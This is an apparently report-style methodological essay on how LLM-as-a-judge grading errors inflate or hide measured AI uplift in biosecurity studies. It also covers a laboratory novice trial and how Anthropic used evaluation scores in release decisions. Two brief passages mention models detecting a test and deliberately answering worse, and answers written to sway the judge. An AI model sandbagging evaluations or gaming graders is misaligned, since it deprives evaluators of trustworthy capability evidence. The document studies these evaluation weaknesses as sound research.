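A judge whose scores never drift can still give the wrong uplift. If it makes the same mistakes equally often in both groups, a real effect usually looks smaller than it is. If it makes mistakes more often in one group (differential grading error), it can create an apparent effect where none exists or hide a real one.

### Equal errors shrink the effect

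Suppose a share p of a group's answers should pass, and the judge has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp. The judge rightly passes p × Se of all the answers. It also wrongly passes some of the remaining 1 − p, so the pass rate it reports is:

observed pass rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

In a hypothetical example, the true pass rates are 5% without AI and 17% with it, close to the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues found among novices. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it gives the right verdict on about 94% of answers.

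| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that should pass | 5% | 17% |
| Answers the judge rightly passes | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Answers the judge wrongly passes | 4.75% | 4.15% |
| Observed pass rate | 9.25% | 19.45% |

The true pass rate is 3.4 times as high with AI as without it, but the observed rate is about 2.1 times as high. Two institutes that tested the same AI system on equally able people could publish these two different ratios simply because one used a perfect judge and the other used this one.

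Subtracting the control group's formula from the AI group's gives a simple rule for the difference:

observed difference = true difference × (Se + Sp − 1)

Here the true difference is 12 percentage points, and the measured difference is 12 × 0.85, or 10.2 points. The multiplier, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often.

Wrong passes cause nearly all the distortion in the ratio. If this judge never passed a bad answer but missed one good answer in ten, both rates would fall by the same proportion, to 4.5% and 15.3%, and the ratio would still be 3.4. If it passed every good answer but also 5% of the bad ones, both rates would rise by nearly the same amount, to 9.75% and 21.15%, and the ratio would fall to about 2.2.

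*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates a group's pass rate if the true rate is below (1 − Sp) ÷ (2 − Se − Sp) and understates it if the true rate is above that. For the judge in the example, the threshold is 33%. Pass rates on very hard tasks are usually lower than that, so such a judge would make both groups look more capable than they are and the AI look less helpful than it is.

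### Unequal errors can create an effect

Now suppose the AI makes no difference, and 5% of answers in each group should pass. The judge's specificity is still 95% for the control group but only 90% for the AI group, perhaps because fluent prose makes a missing step harder to notice. The observed pass rates are 9.25% and 14%, so AI assistance seems to raise the chance of success by a factor of about 1.5.

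When the true rates are equal, the false difference is:

false difference = p × (gap in sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (gap in wrong-pass rates)

When 5% of answers are correct both with and without AI assistance, the measured uplift rises by 4.75 percentage points if the judge's rate of passing incorrect answers is five points higher for the assisted group. If its rate of passing correct answers is five points higher for that group instead, the measured uplift rises by only 0.25 points.

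In a larger study, the false difference of 4.75 points is more likely to be statistically significant. With 100 answers per group, it is about one standard error, so most researchers would dismiss it. With 500 per group, it is about 2.4 standard errors and would be significant about two times in three.

Differential error is also hard to rule out. Experts would have to mark about 430 truly failing answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 90% specificity. Many uplift studies don't have that many answers, so a check that finds no differential error may have been too small to detect it.

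In real data, a judge's errors can differ enough between groups to reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example with two small language models that answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known right answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. By its raw verdicts, Gemma 3 was 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 17.3. With a different judge, Gemma 4, the gap was 11.5 points in the same wrong direction. The study compared models rather than people with and without AI, but the same arithmetic applies.

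### What happens to graded scores

Suppose every unassisted answer deserves a 6 out of 10 and every AI-assisted answer deserves an 8.

| What the judge does | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores correctly | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Adds one point to every answer | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Adds three points, but the scale stops at 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Moves every score halfway toward 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
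| Adds one point to AI-assisted answers only | 6 | 9 | 3 |

If a judge's scores are all off by the same amount, the error cancels in the difference between the assisted and unassisted groups' means, but it changes their ratio. For example, if the judge adds one point to every score, means of 2 and 4 become 3 and 5, so "twice as good" becomes 1.7 times as good. The error can also change the difference in pass rates at a fixed cutoff, as a harsher judge would.

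A judge that avoids very high and very low scores compresses the scale, which shrinks the measured difference between people with and without AI assistance. Expressing that difference in standard deviations can partly correct for this, because compression also narrows the spread of scores. But the judge's random errors may not shrink along with the real differences between answers, so the effect can still look too small.

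A ceiling on scores is worse than an error that can be corrected later, because if the judge gives full marks to both a good plan and an excellent one, no adjustment can recover the difference. If the judge favors one group, the measured uplift is off by the same number of points.

### Why a judge may treat AI-assisted prose differently

People write differently when they use a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that free-text responses averaged 92 words with AI access and 41 without it. After statistical adjustment, responses with AI access were about 38 words longer on average. They also had more step-by-step lists and more connecting words such as "therefore", which the researchers took as signs that the responses often contained text written by a model.

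Each of these features could earn a response points that its content doesn't deserve. A long answer gives a judge more places to find something that seems to meet a criterion. Numbered steps can make a plan look complete even if a necessary step is missing. If participants paste in a model's prose, a judge that favours writing like its own will favour their group. The same features could also lower the AI group's scores, since its responses were about a tenth of a standard deviation less clear.

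*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates a judge that rewards length. Two versions of an AI system each wrote 60 pieces of feedback. The version that wrote plainly and briefly was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower than the other. Judge and human scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.83, so an ordinary agreement check would have missed the bias. In an uplift study, the AI group usually writes more, so the same bias would tend to exaggerate the benefit of AI.

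Arawjo also gives an example using 860 real essays by American students learning English. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the four essay topics (p = 0.47). Six model judges scored the same essays, and their average agreed with the human scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which many researchers would consider substantial. But the judges scored one topic 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and another 0.06 points too low. As a result, their scores differed highly significantly between topics on a standard test (p = 0.0002). The example shows how easily a small differential error can produce a false finding. It doesn't show how judges respond to AI-assisted writing, because nobody had used AI to write these essays.

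Judges with high agreement can still produce false differences between groups. In Arawjo's simulations of scores from 1 to 5, these were most common when agreement statistics were between about 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a precise judge has little random error to obscure a small bias toward one group. With binary scores, better agreement reduced the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false positive about 37% of the time.

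There is little direct evidence from people working with and without AI. In the German law study by Nagl and colleagues, the model judge and the human reviewers found similar advantages for AI assistance, but the reviewers marked too few solutions to rule out a sizeable bias.

### A field experiment with a lenient judge

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger workplace experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. All of them could use Microsoft's Copilot, so the experiment measured the effect of different ways of working with AI rather than the effect of access to it.

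In the first task, pairs of employees wrote a plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs used Copilot however they liked. The researchers told the other half to follow a protocol: meet online, discuss the plan aloud and ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. GPT-4o-mini scored each plan three times on a 22-point rubric, and the researchers used the median. Plans from the pairs assigned to the protocol averaged 10.7 points, about five fewer than the other pairs' plans. Many of the assigned pairs could not carry out the protocol. Of the 62 that submitted a plan and reported how they had worked, only 22 had followed it as intended, and those 22 averaged 12.5 points. The protocol may not explain the whole gap, because the pairs assigned to it worked in the afternoon while the others worked in the morning, and 27% of the assigned pairs produced no plan, compared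 with 4% of the others.

Human raters who knew neither the condition nor the judge's score marked a sample of plans from this task and documents from a second one. For the 61 documents that two raters finished marking, the judge gave an average of 15.6 points and the humans 10.7, a difference of 4.9. This difference did not vary significantly between the conditions in either task (p = 0.18 and p = 0.12).

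The check by Farach and colleagues is too small to support their conclusion that differential grading error does not distort their estimates. It covers 61 documents across two tasks and two conditions, or about 15 per combination. If the judge's excess varies between documents with a standard deviation of four points, it would have to differ between conditions by about three points, more than half the measured effect, before the difference would usually be statistically significant.

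The result is also weak evidence about comparisons with unaided work. Both groups wrote with Copilot, so any judge bias toward machine-written prose would have raised both groups' scores.

The judge's scores depended strongly on length. On the first task, their rank correlation with word count was 0.65. Pairs assigned to the protocol wrote 454 words on average, while the others wrote 740. When Farach and colleagues adjusted for word count, the gap between the two groups' scores fell by about a third, from 4.96 to 3.34 points.

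That adjustment may remove too much. The rubric gave points for each opportunity and risk that a plan described, up to three of each, so some of the longer plans probably deserved higher scores. If the protocol left pairs less time to write, shorter plans would be part of the protocol's real effect.

The second task shows how scores bunched at the maximum can distort the measured effect. Each employee wrote a response to three common concerns about AI, after either ordinary Copilot training or training that presented AI as a "thought partner". The judge gave 68% of the responses full marks, 20 out of 20. In the sample that people also marked, the judge averaged 17.3 and the human raters 11.8, so people saw many more flaws.

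Average scores were 17.3 after ordinary training and 18.1 after the other kind, not a significant difference. But the shares with full marks were 62% and 77% respectively, which was a significant difference (odds ratio 2.07). Farach and colleagues chose to count perfect scores after seeing how many there were, and they present the result as exploratory. The difference was no longer significant when they lowered the cutoff to 17. Human scores on all the responses would settle the question better than another analysis of the judge's scores, because the judge gave most responses the same mark.

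### How far the novice biology result depends on grading

The study by Zhang and colleagues is less exposed to these problems than one might expect from its subject, because a program could check the answers to most of its questions.

| Task set | What participants submitted | Tasks, and people per task |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | All the correct statements in a list | 60, with 2 each |
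| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | All the correct statements in a list | 40, with 2 each |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | All the correct statements in a list | 40, with 2 each |
| LAB-Bench | One option | 28, with 2 each |
| Humanity's Last Exam | One option or a short answer (the paper describes it both ways) | 18, with 1 each |
| World Class Biology | Short written answers, with up to five parts | 20, with 2 each |
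| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Solutions to coding problems | 3, with 15 each |
| Long-Form Virology | A design in six parts | 1, with 15 |

By these numbers, about three-quarters of the attempts were on questions with a list of options. On the three tests with several correct statements, an answer counted as accurate only if the participant chose exactly the right set. The researchers also counted how many changes would have corrected each answer, which gives credit for near misses. Exact matching makes lucky guesses rare when the list is long. Someone choosing at random would get the right set about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

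World Class Biology was the clearest case of free-text answers, and Long-Form Virology was graded with a rubric. The methods section doesn't specify whether people or a model graded the written answers, coding problems and virology designs.

The abstract describes the headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) as how many times more accurate the AI group was, but the results section labels the interval as an odds ratio interval. With 5% accuracy in the control group, an odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to about 18% accuracy with AI (interval 12% to 27%). The AI group would then be about 3.6 times as accurate as the control group (interval about 2.4 to 5.3).

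A judge's taste in prose is unlikely to explain this result, because two of the large gains came from tests with an answer key. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. On Long-Form Virology, the control group scored slightly higher (0.582 compared with 0.534), but the difference was not significant. The researchers suspect that AI helped less there because they gave both groups the main scientific paper on the subject. Most of the study's questions listed answer options, so the headline figure is weak evidence about how much AI improves written plans.

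### Correcting pass rates with sensitivity and specificity

If experts mark a sample of the answers, an evaluator can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and work backward from the observed pass rate:

corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges. In the first example, the correction gives the true rates of 17%, from (0.1945 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, and 5%, from (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85.

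These results depend on knowing the judge's error rates exactly. Suppose instead that each group has 1,000 answers and experts mark a random 200 from each. By a standard approximation, the corrected rate for the control group would be 5%, plus or minus about 4.2 points. Using only the 200 expert marks would give a margin of about 3 points. The correction adds information from the judge's grades, but it also adds uncertainty about the judge's specificity, which can outweigh the benefit when few answers pass. For the AI group, the margin is about 4.8 points with the correction and 5.2 with expert marks alone, so the judge helps slightly.

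One shortcut is to estimate the judge's error rates once and apply them to every answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. It estimates the judge's sensitivity at 87% and its specificity at 97% from 164 pairs, then uses these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. It acknowledges that this assumes both rates are constant across all of them. The specificity estimate comes from 94 pairs, and its 95% interval runs from about 91% to 99%, so the judge could be wrongly accepting between about 1% and 9% of dissimilar pairs.

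In an uplift study, correcting both groups' pass rates with one group's error rates can make a false effect larger. In the earlier example, AI makes no difference, and the judge's specificity is 95% for the control group and 90% for the AI group. If the evaluator uses the control group's error rates for both, the corrected pass rates are 5% for the control group and (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 10.6%, for the AI group. The correction raises the false ratio between the AI and control pass rates from 1.5 to 2.1.

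Fiedler found the same thing in the biology comparison. Applying one set of error rates to both models pushed the estimate further in the wrong direction, from 12.7 points to 33. Separate error rates removed most of that bias, but the interval ran from about 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. It was too wide to be useful because dividing by a J close to zero magnifies small errors in the estimates.

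Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group, and the difference between the two with an interval, before applying the same error rates to both. But equal values of J don't show that the judge treats the groups alike. Suppose the judge is more lenient with AI-assisted prose, with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity for the assisted group and 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for the control group. J is 0.85 for both. If the true pass rate were 5% in each group, the observed rates would be 14.25% for the assisted group and 9.25% for the control group. Evaluators therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

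### Prediction-powered inference

A more flexible method uses the judge's scores as predictions of the experts' scores, and uses the answers that experts have marked to remove the average error. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. It works for graded and binary scores, and in its simplest form the corrected mean is:

corrected mean = judge's mean over all answers + mean of (expert's score − judge's score) over the marked answers

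Suppose each group has 200 answers, scored from 0 to 10, and experts mark a random 40 from each.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean over 200 answers | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Expert minus judge, averaged over 40 answers | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Corrected mean | 4.7 | 5.3 | 0.6 |

The judge scored both groups too high, but the AI group more so, and that difference accounted for more than half of the apparent uplift. The correction also widens the interval. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and its errors have one of 1.5 points and are unrelated to the scores, the 95% interval is about 1.0 to 1.8 for the raw uplift and −0.2 to 1.4 for the corrected uplift. Subtracting 0.8 and keeping the raw interval's width would understate the uncertainty, because 80 expert marks give only an estimate of the bias.

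The judge still contributes something. If the evaluator had thrown away its scores and used only the expert marks, the interval would have been about 2.2 points wide instead of 1.5. Arawjo gives a formula for how many expert marks the combined data are worth:

effective number of expert marks = n ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N)]

Here n is the number of answers experts mark in a group, N is the total number of answers in that group, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts' marks. In the example, ρ² is 0.64 and the 40 expert marks are worth about 82.

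Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge becomes worthwhile when ρ² is about 0.4 and isn't worth using below 0.2. But the benefit also depends on having many more answers than expert marks. If a study has 50 answers per group and experts mark 30 of them, adding a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 makes the estimate about as precise as 36 expert marks would alone, so it would be simpler to have the experts mark the other 20.

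Arawjo and Fiedler both use a refined version, PPI++, which gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the experts' scores poorly. If the judge is useless, the estimate becomes the experts' own average, which avoids the instability of dividing by a small J. Fiedler reports that PPI++ was also more efficient than the sensitivity-and-specificity correction in simulations from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), especially with poor judges.

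In the simulation with plain and long-winded feedback, 15 human marks per version were enough for Arawjo to recover a 1.43-point advantage for the plain version, close to the true 1.5. With the real essays, the corrected test no longer found a difference between topics (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of 30 human-marked essays per topic, the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them, the usual allowance for false alarms.

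The method did less well in Fiedler's biology comparison. It correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true value. When a judge is this poor, no correction can safely replace more expert marks.

The correction depends on conditions the evaluator controls. Experts have to mark a random sample from each group, because a sample of convenient or doubtful answers would give the wrong average error. Arawjo advises at least 30 answers per group. The evaluator must not have used the same answers to improve the judge's prompt or rubric. If each participant answers several questions, the answers aren't independent, so the calculation has to treat the participant as the unit of analysis. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs.

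The correction can also only bring the judge's scores closer to the experts' scores. If the experts are themselves too generous to polished prose, the corrected uplift will keep their bias, and its uncertainty interval won't account for it.

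## Does a well-scored written answer show that someone could do the task?

Even if a judge scores every answer exactly as experts would, a high score doesn't show that the person who wrote the answer could do the task, because neither the judge nor the experts saw anyone try it.

### From a score to a decision about risk

An evaluator has to make four inferences to reach a conclusion about risk. Each requires different evidence, and the form of the score helps with only some of them.

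| Inference | Evidence it needs | What the form of the score can do |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets the rubric | Expert marks on a sample of answers from both groups | A lot, because it affects the judge's reliability and how easily people can find its errors |
| An answer that meets the rubric is a sound plan | Review by experts who didn't write the rubric, and laboratory tests of plans with high and low scores | A little, by showing which requirements the plan meets |
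| The person could carry out the plan | A trial in which people attempt the task | Nothing |
| The result applies to the risk in question | An account of who might cause harm, by what route, and what stands in their way | Very little, though a full range of scores tells a decision-maker more than a pass rate |

In an invented example, a judge passes 100 plans, of which 85 meet the rubric. A skilled person could make 80% of those 85 work, and a novice could carry out a quarter of the workable ones. If none of the 15 wrongly passed plans would work, the novice would succeed with 17 of the 100. With a perfect judge, all 100 passed plans would meet the rubric, and the novice would succeed with 20. Better grading may therefore do little to close the gap between a good answer and a completed task.

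A low score doesn't prove that someone can't do the task, either. People leave out details they consider obvious, and some laboratory skills are hard to put into words.

### When a good plan fails and a bad plan passes

As the dye task showed, a judge can fail a sound plan that adds dye to the drink instead of using separate standards, or give a high total to a detailed plan that has no way to turn a reading into a concentration. Whether anyone notices either error depends partly on whether the score is binary, graded or explained.

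| Form of score | Sound plan that uses an unlisted method | Detailed plan without an essential step |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no for the whole answer | Can pass if the rubric asks only whether the plan would work, but a fail gives no clue to the reason | Can fail, but a pass gives no clue that a step is missing |
| Yes-or-no checklist | Fails the criteria that assume the usual method, a pattern that a reader may notice | The omission shows in the separate marks but not in the total |
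| One overall grade | May get a middling grade and look like a mediocre plan | May get a high grade if the rest is good |
| Scale that stops at the first unmet requirement | Gets a low score if it replaces an early requirement | Gets a low score if the rubric lists the step |

Written reasons can improve any of these. If a judge writes "prepares no separate standards and adds dye to the drink instead", a chemist will recognise the alternative method. But the chemist has to read the reasons for failed answers as well as passed ones. Reasons are less useful for spotting omissions unless the judge must address each essential step separately.

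A judge can distort measured uplift by failing sound plans or passing unsound ones. Suppose 10 people without AI write sound plans, all using the method listed in the rubric. With AI, 20 people write sound plans, but 12 of them use a method that the chatbot often suggests and the rubric omits. A judge that follows the rubric passes 10 plans from the first group and 8 from the second, so AI seems slightly harmful although it doubled the number of sound plans. AI can also seem more helpful than it is if it adds enough relevant detail to lift unsound plans over the pass mark. People and models can also write answers to influence the judge, which raises the score without improving the plan.

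If nobody knew to include a requirement in the rubric, no form of scoring can make up for the omission. The dye plan got full credit for using plain water as its blank. But if the drink is cloudy, it will block some light whatever its dye content, and the result will be too high. A judge could apply the rubric perfectly and still miss this. Trying the method on a cloudy drink with a known amount of dye would reveal the problem.

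### A trial that measured what people did

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial that tested people's laboratory work instead of their written answers. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. About four in five were undergraduates. Seventy-six could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

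The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used separate, low-risk materials for each. Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Instruments measured most of the results. In the pipetting task, for example, participants diluted a yellow dye into 15 samples, and a plate reader measured how much light each absorbed. To succeed, they had to keep both the error and the variation between repeated samples within 5% at every dilution. Someone could describe this procedure perfectly in writing and still miss that target. So few people met it at first that on the second day the researchers added an easier 10% target, which let people move on to other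 tasks.

The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, so a preference for polished prose couldn't affect the result. The researchers still had to decide what counted as success. After the study ended, but before they knew which group was which, they lowered the virus-production target to a fifth of its original level because participants had received only small amounts of DNA.

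The main outcome was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours the group with AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three main tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Completed the cell task, among people who followed the protocol | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

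The result in the last row is statistically significant but weak evidence by itself. The researchers tested only for a benefit, not for harm, and did not correct for testing several tasks. Excluding people who dropped out can also make the groups less comparable.

The trial was too small to settle the main question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The observed rates were much lower, so the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

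After seeing the results, the researchers used a Bayesian model to combine the five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate benefit is therefore more likely than harm, but the data are compatible with both.

### What pass or fail missed in the laboratory

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. A statistical model comparing the furthest step each person reached gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. The AI group completed the cell task about six days sooner.

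Even with objective outcomes, a graded measure picked up progress that pass-or-fail scoring missed. But the 21 steps aren't independent results, because someone who gets further on a task is also counted at every earlier step. More progress also isn't the same as success, since on the DNA task the AI group was ahead at every step except the last.

The records also suggest where the help failed. On the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but they weren't noticeably more likely to request the right ones. An expert could have found these errors in a written plan, so the problem was partly in the planning. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they learned something from demonstrations that they didn't learn from text.

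### Why the trial doesn't show that text grading was wrong

Written tests have produced much larger effects. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were more than three times as accurate with AI, and AISI estimated that AI raised the odds of writing a feasible virology plan almost fivefold. The size of these effects doesn't necessarily mean that the graders were too generous.

The laboratory trial can't establish that, because it differed from Zhang and colleagues' study in several ways. Most of Zhang and colleagues' questions had an answer key, and their participants, most with scientific or technical backgrounds, answered within hours. The laboratory participants had up to 156 hours and unlimited attempts, so people without AI had time to learn from their mistakes and catch up. The two studies also used different models. The trial's researchers warn that their results don't estimate what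 later models or more skilled users could achieve.

Ratios also make the studies look less alike than they are. In the cell task, 55% of people succeeded without AI, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the control group's accuracy was 5%, so the ratio could have been as high as 20.

A better test would use written and practical results from the same people. Before starting each laboratory task, participants would write a plan, and a judge that didn't know which group they were in would score it. Researchers could then check whether participants with higher-scoring plans were more successful.

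They would also need to compare task completion between people in different groups with similar plan scores. Suppose that among people who scored 8 out of 10, 60% of those without AI completed the task, compared with 30% of those with it. That would suggest that AI had improved the writing more than the ability to do the work, and the written scores would exaggerate uplift. If the completion rates were similar, the scores would be a better substitute for the practical result.

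The cell task would suit this test best, because 95 of the 153 participants succeeded and 58 didn't. Only nine people completed all three main tasks, too few to show which plans predicted success.

### What researchers say about their own measurements

Choosing the right outcome is also difficult outside written work. Paskov and colleagues conducted their 16 interviews in July and August 2025. Their interviewees had worked on 16 studies in total, including six on biology and seven that aimed in some way to assess worst-case misuse.

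Several people worried that the tasks in their studies weren't realistic. One, who was designing a cybersecurity study, asked whether its simulated network resembled a real target. If it didn't, they said, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

Another pointed out that researchers have to limit which ways of causing harm they study to make the research feasible. If AI doesn't help with one route, it may still help with others. This resembles the problem of the unlisted method, but better grading can't make up for the omission because the study leaves out a whole route.

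The researchers proposed using several measures of performance and scoring sub-tasks separately. They also suggested that, before a study, experts and decision-makers say how well its tasks represent the real activity and record what each possible result would imply, so that nobody can decide a task was unrealistic only after seeing an unwelcome result.

Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. Their interviews show what practitioners regard as problems but don't measure how much those problems distort results. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the study largely lacks the views of people who use these results to make release decisions.

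### The case for cheap written tests

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence about AI and biological risk. Theoretical arguments are the weakest, followed by computer-based tests of models, then uplift studies in real laboratories. Incidents and near misses would be the strongest, though investigators might struggle to prove that an attacker couldn't have succeeded without AI. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, develops computer-based tests itself, so it has an interest in their reputation.

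Uplift studies based on written plans do not fit obviously into this ranking, but they probably belong between the computer-based tests and the laboratory studies. They have a control group, unlike tests of models alone, but nobody carries out the plans.

The main argument for written tests is that they are cheaper than laboratory studies and easier to repeat. SecureBio estimates that developing a written test costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a laboratory study large enough to give clear results costs millions. Once developed, a written test can be run on each new model before release. Researchers might repeat a laboratory study only once a year, and companies release several new models in that time. Without written tests, decisions would often have to be made with no new evidence.

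Written tests can also help rule out a danger. If a model can't explain the basic steps of a procedure after evaluators have tried hard to get its best answer, it's unlikely to guide a novice through them.

SecureBio suggests using laboratory studies to make the cheaper tests more informative. If a model failed to warn participants about a common mistake, researchers could write a test question about it and see whether newer models do better. If the differences between models on such questions matched their differences in uplift studies, the questions could replace some later trials. SecureBio calls these measures "correlates of uplift". Establishing such a correlation requires both kinds of result for several models or tasks, so one trial is not enough.

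### The case against relying on them

Scores on written answers may be too low if evaluators used poor prompts or withheld tools that a determined user would have, or if the model detected the test and gave worse answers than it could have. They may be too high if the answers appeared in the model's training data. SecureBio acknowledges that researchers don't understand well how scores relate to potential harm. A small improvement in a score could correspond to a large change in practical usefulness, or to no change.

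Ruling out a danger is especially risky when the judge wrongly fails good answers. Suppose a model writes 20 plans, and each has a 10% chance of being sound. If the judge passes 90% of sound plans and no unsound ones, there is about a 15% chance that it passes none of the 20. If it passes only 30% of sound plans, perhaps because the rubric omits the model's usual method, that chance rises to about 54%. An evaluator who saw no passes could then wrongly conclude that the model cannot write a sound plan.

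Giving high total scores to unworkable plans matters more when an evaluator wants to conclude that a model is dangerous, because this error could lead to needless restrictions. SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a catastrophic biological risk does far more harm than a false alarm. On that view, evaluators who want to rule out a danger should have experts read many of the answers that the judge marked as failures.

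A test also can't rule out danger once models score highly on it. A high score might mean that a model is dangerous or only that it is good at this kind of writing, and the test can't distinguish the two.

### How Anthropic has used scores in its decisions

In a 2025 Anthropic uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

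With nine people in each group, such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.4 standard deviations. Anthropic also used expert testing and automated evaluations. Its *System card* (2025) reports that the company couldn't rule out a level of uplift that called for stricter safeguards, so it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards. This caution makes sense when the evidence comes from so few people.

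A year later, Anthropic relied on automated tests and other evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes two "long-form virology tasks" that test whether a model can design complex processes for obtaining a virus. SecureBio, Deloitte and the consultancy Signature Science helped develop these tasks, which are separate from AISI's long-form tasks. Anthropic calls a score above 0.80 notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one task and 0.872 on the other.

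The first score is so close to the threshold that random variation could easily explain the difference. The card's discussion of these results doesn't state a margin of error or whether people or a model graded the work, and it refers readers to earlier cards for details of the tests. Without knowing how often the grader agrees with experts, readers can't tell whether 0.802 is meaningfully different from 0.78.

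Anthropic also tested several versions of the model from different points in training and reported the highest score on each test. This is a cautious way to estimate what the model can do, but it raises the score. If five versions each had a true score of 0.78, and their measured scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest would average about 0.803. Scores chosen this way are comparable between models only if developers test a similar number of versions of each model.

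The exact score probably made no difference to Anthropic's decision about Opus 5, and a score of 0.79 would almost certainly have led to the same one. A model reaches CB-1, one of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic considers it hard to be sure whether any model has reached this threshold. It treated Opus 5 as if it had, because Opus 5 is more capable overall than earlier models it had treated that way, and it applied the same protections as for the previous Opus model.

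A model reaches the CB-2 threshold, which concerns new types of weapon, if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 or slightly better on Anthropic's automated tests, but Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable in this area and below the threshold.

That judgement rested partly on a small experiment. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts, delivering 17 unranked designs in one and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

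This task resembles a real research project more closely than a written test does, so it can reveal weaknesses that a high score hides. But it consisted of three runs and tested the models working alone. A scientist working with Opus 5 might have told it to stop checking and continue. Anthropic conducted no uplift trial for Opus 5 because it judged that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5. There is therefore no direct evidence of how much such supervision would help.

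### Thresholds that no score can settle

A developer can also change the conclusion by redefining the threshold. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 used to cover models that could significantly help people develop new weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi argues that the current wording, which refers to replacing rare experts, is strictly harder to meet and ignores other ways a model could help. For example, a model that made an existing team much faster might have met the old definition but not the new one. Better grading could not resolve this dispute, because it is about which kinds of help matter.

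*Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic also now puts less emphasis on whether a model passes each threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This avoids giving too much weight to a difference as small as 0.802 against 0.80. It also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because they can't recalculate a judgement as they could a score.

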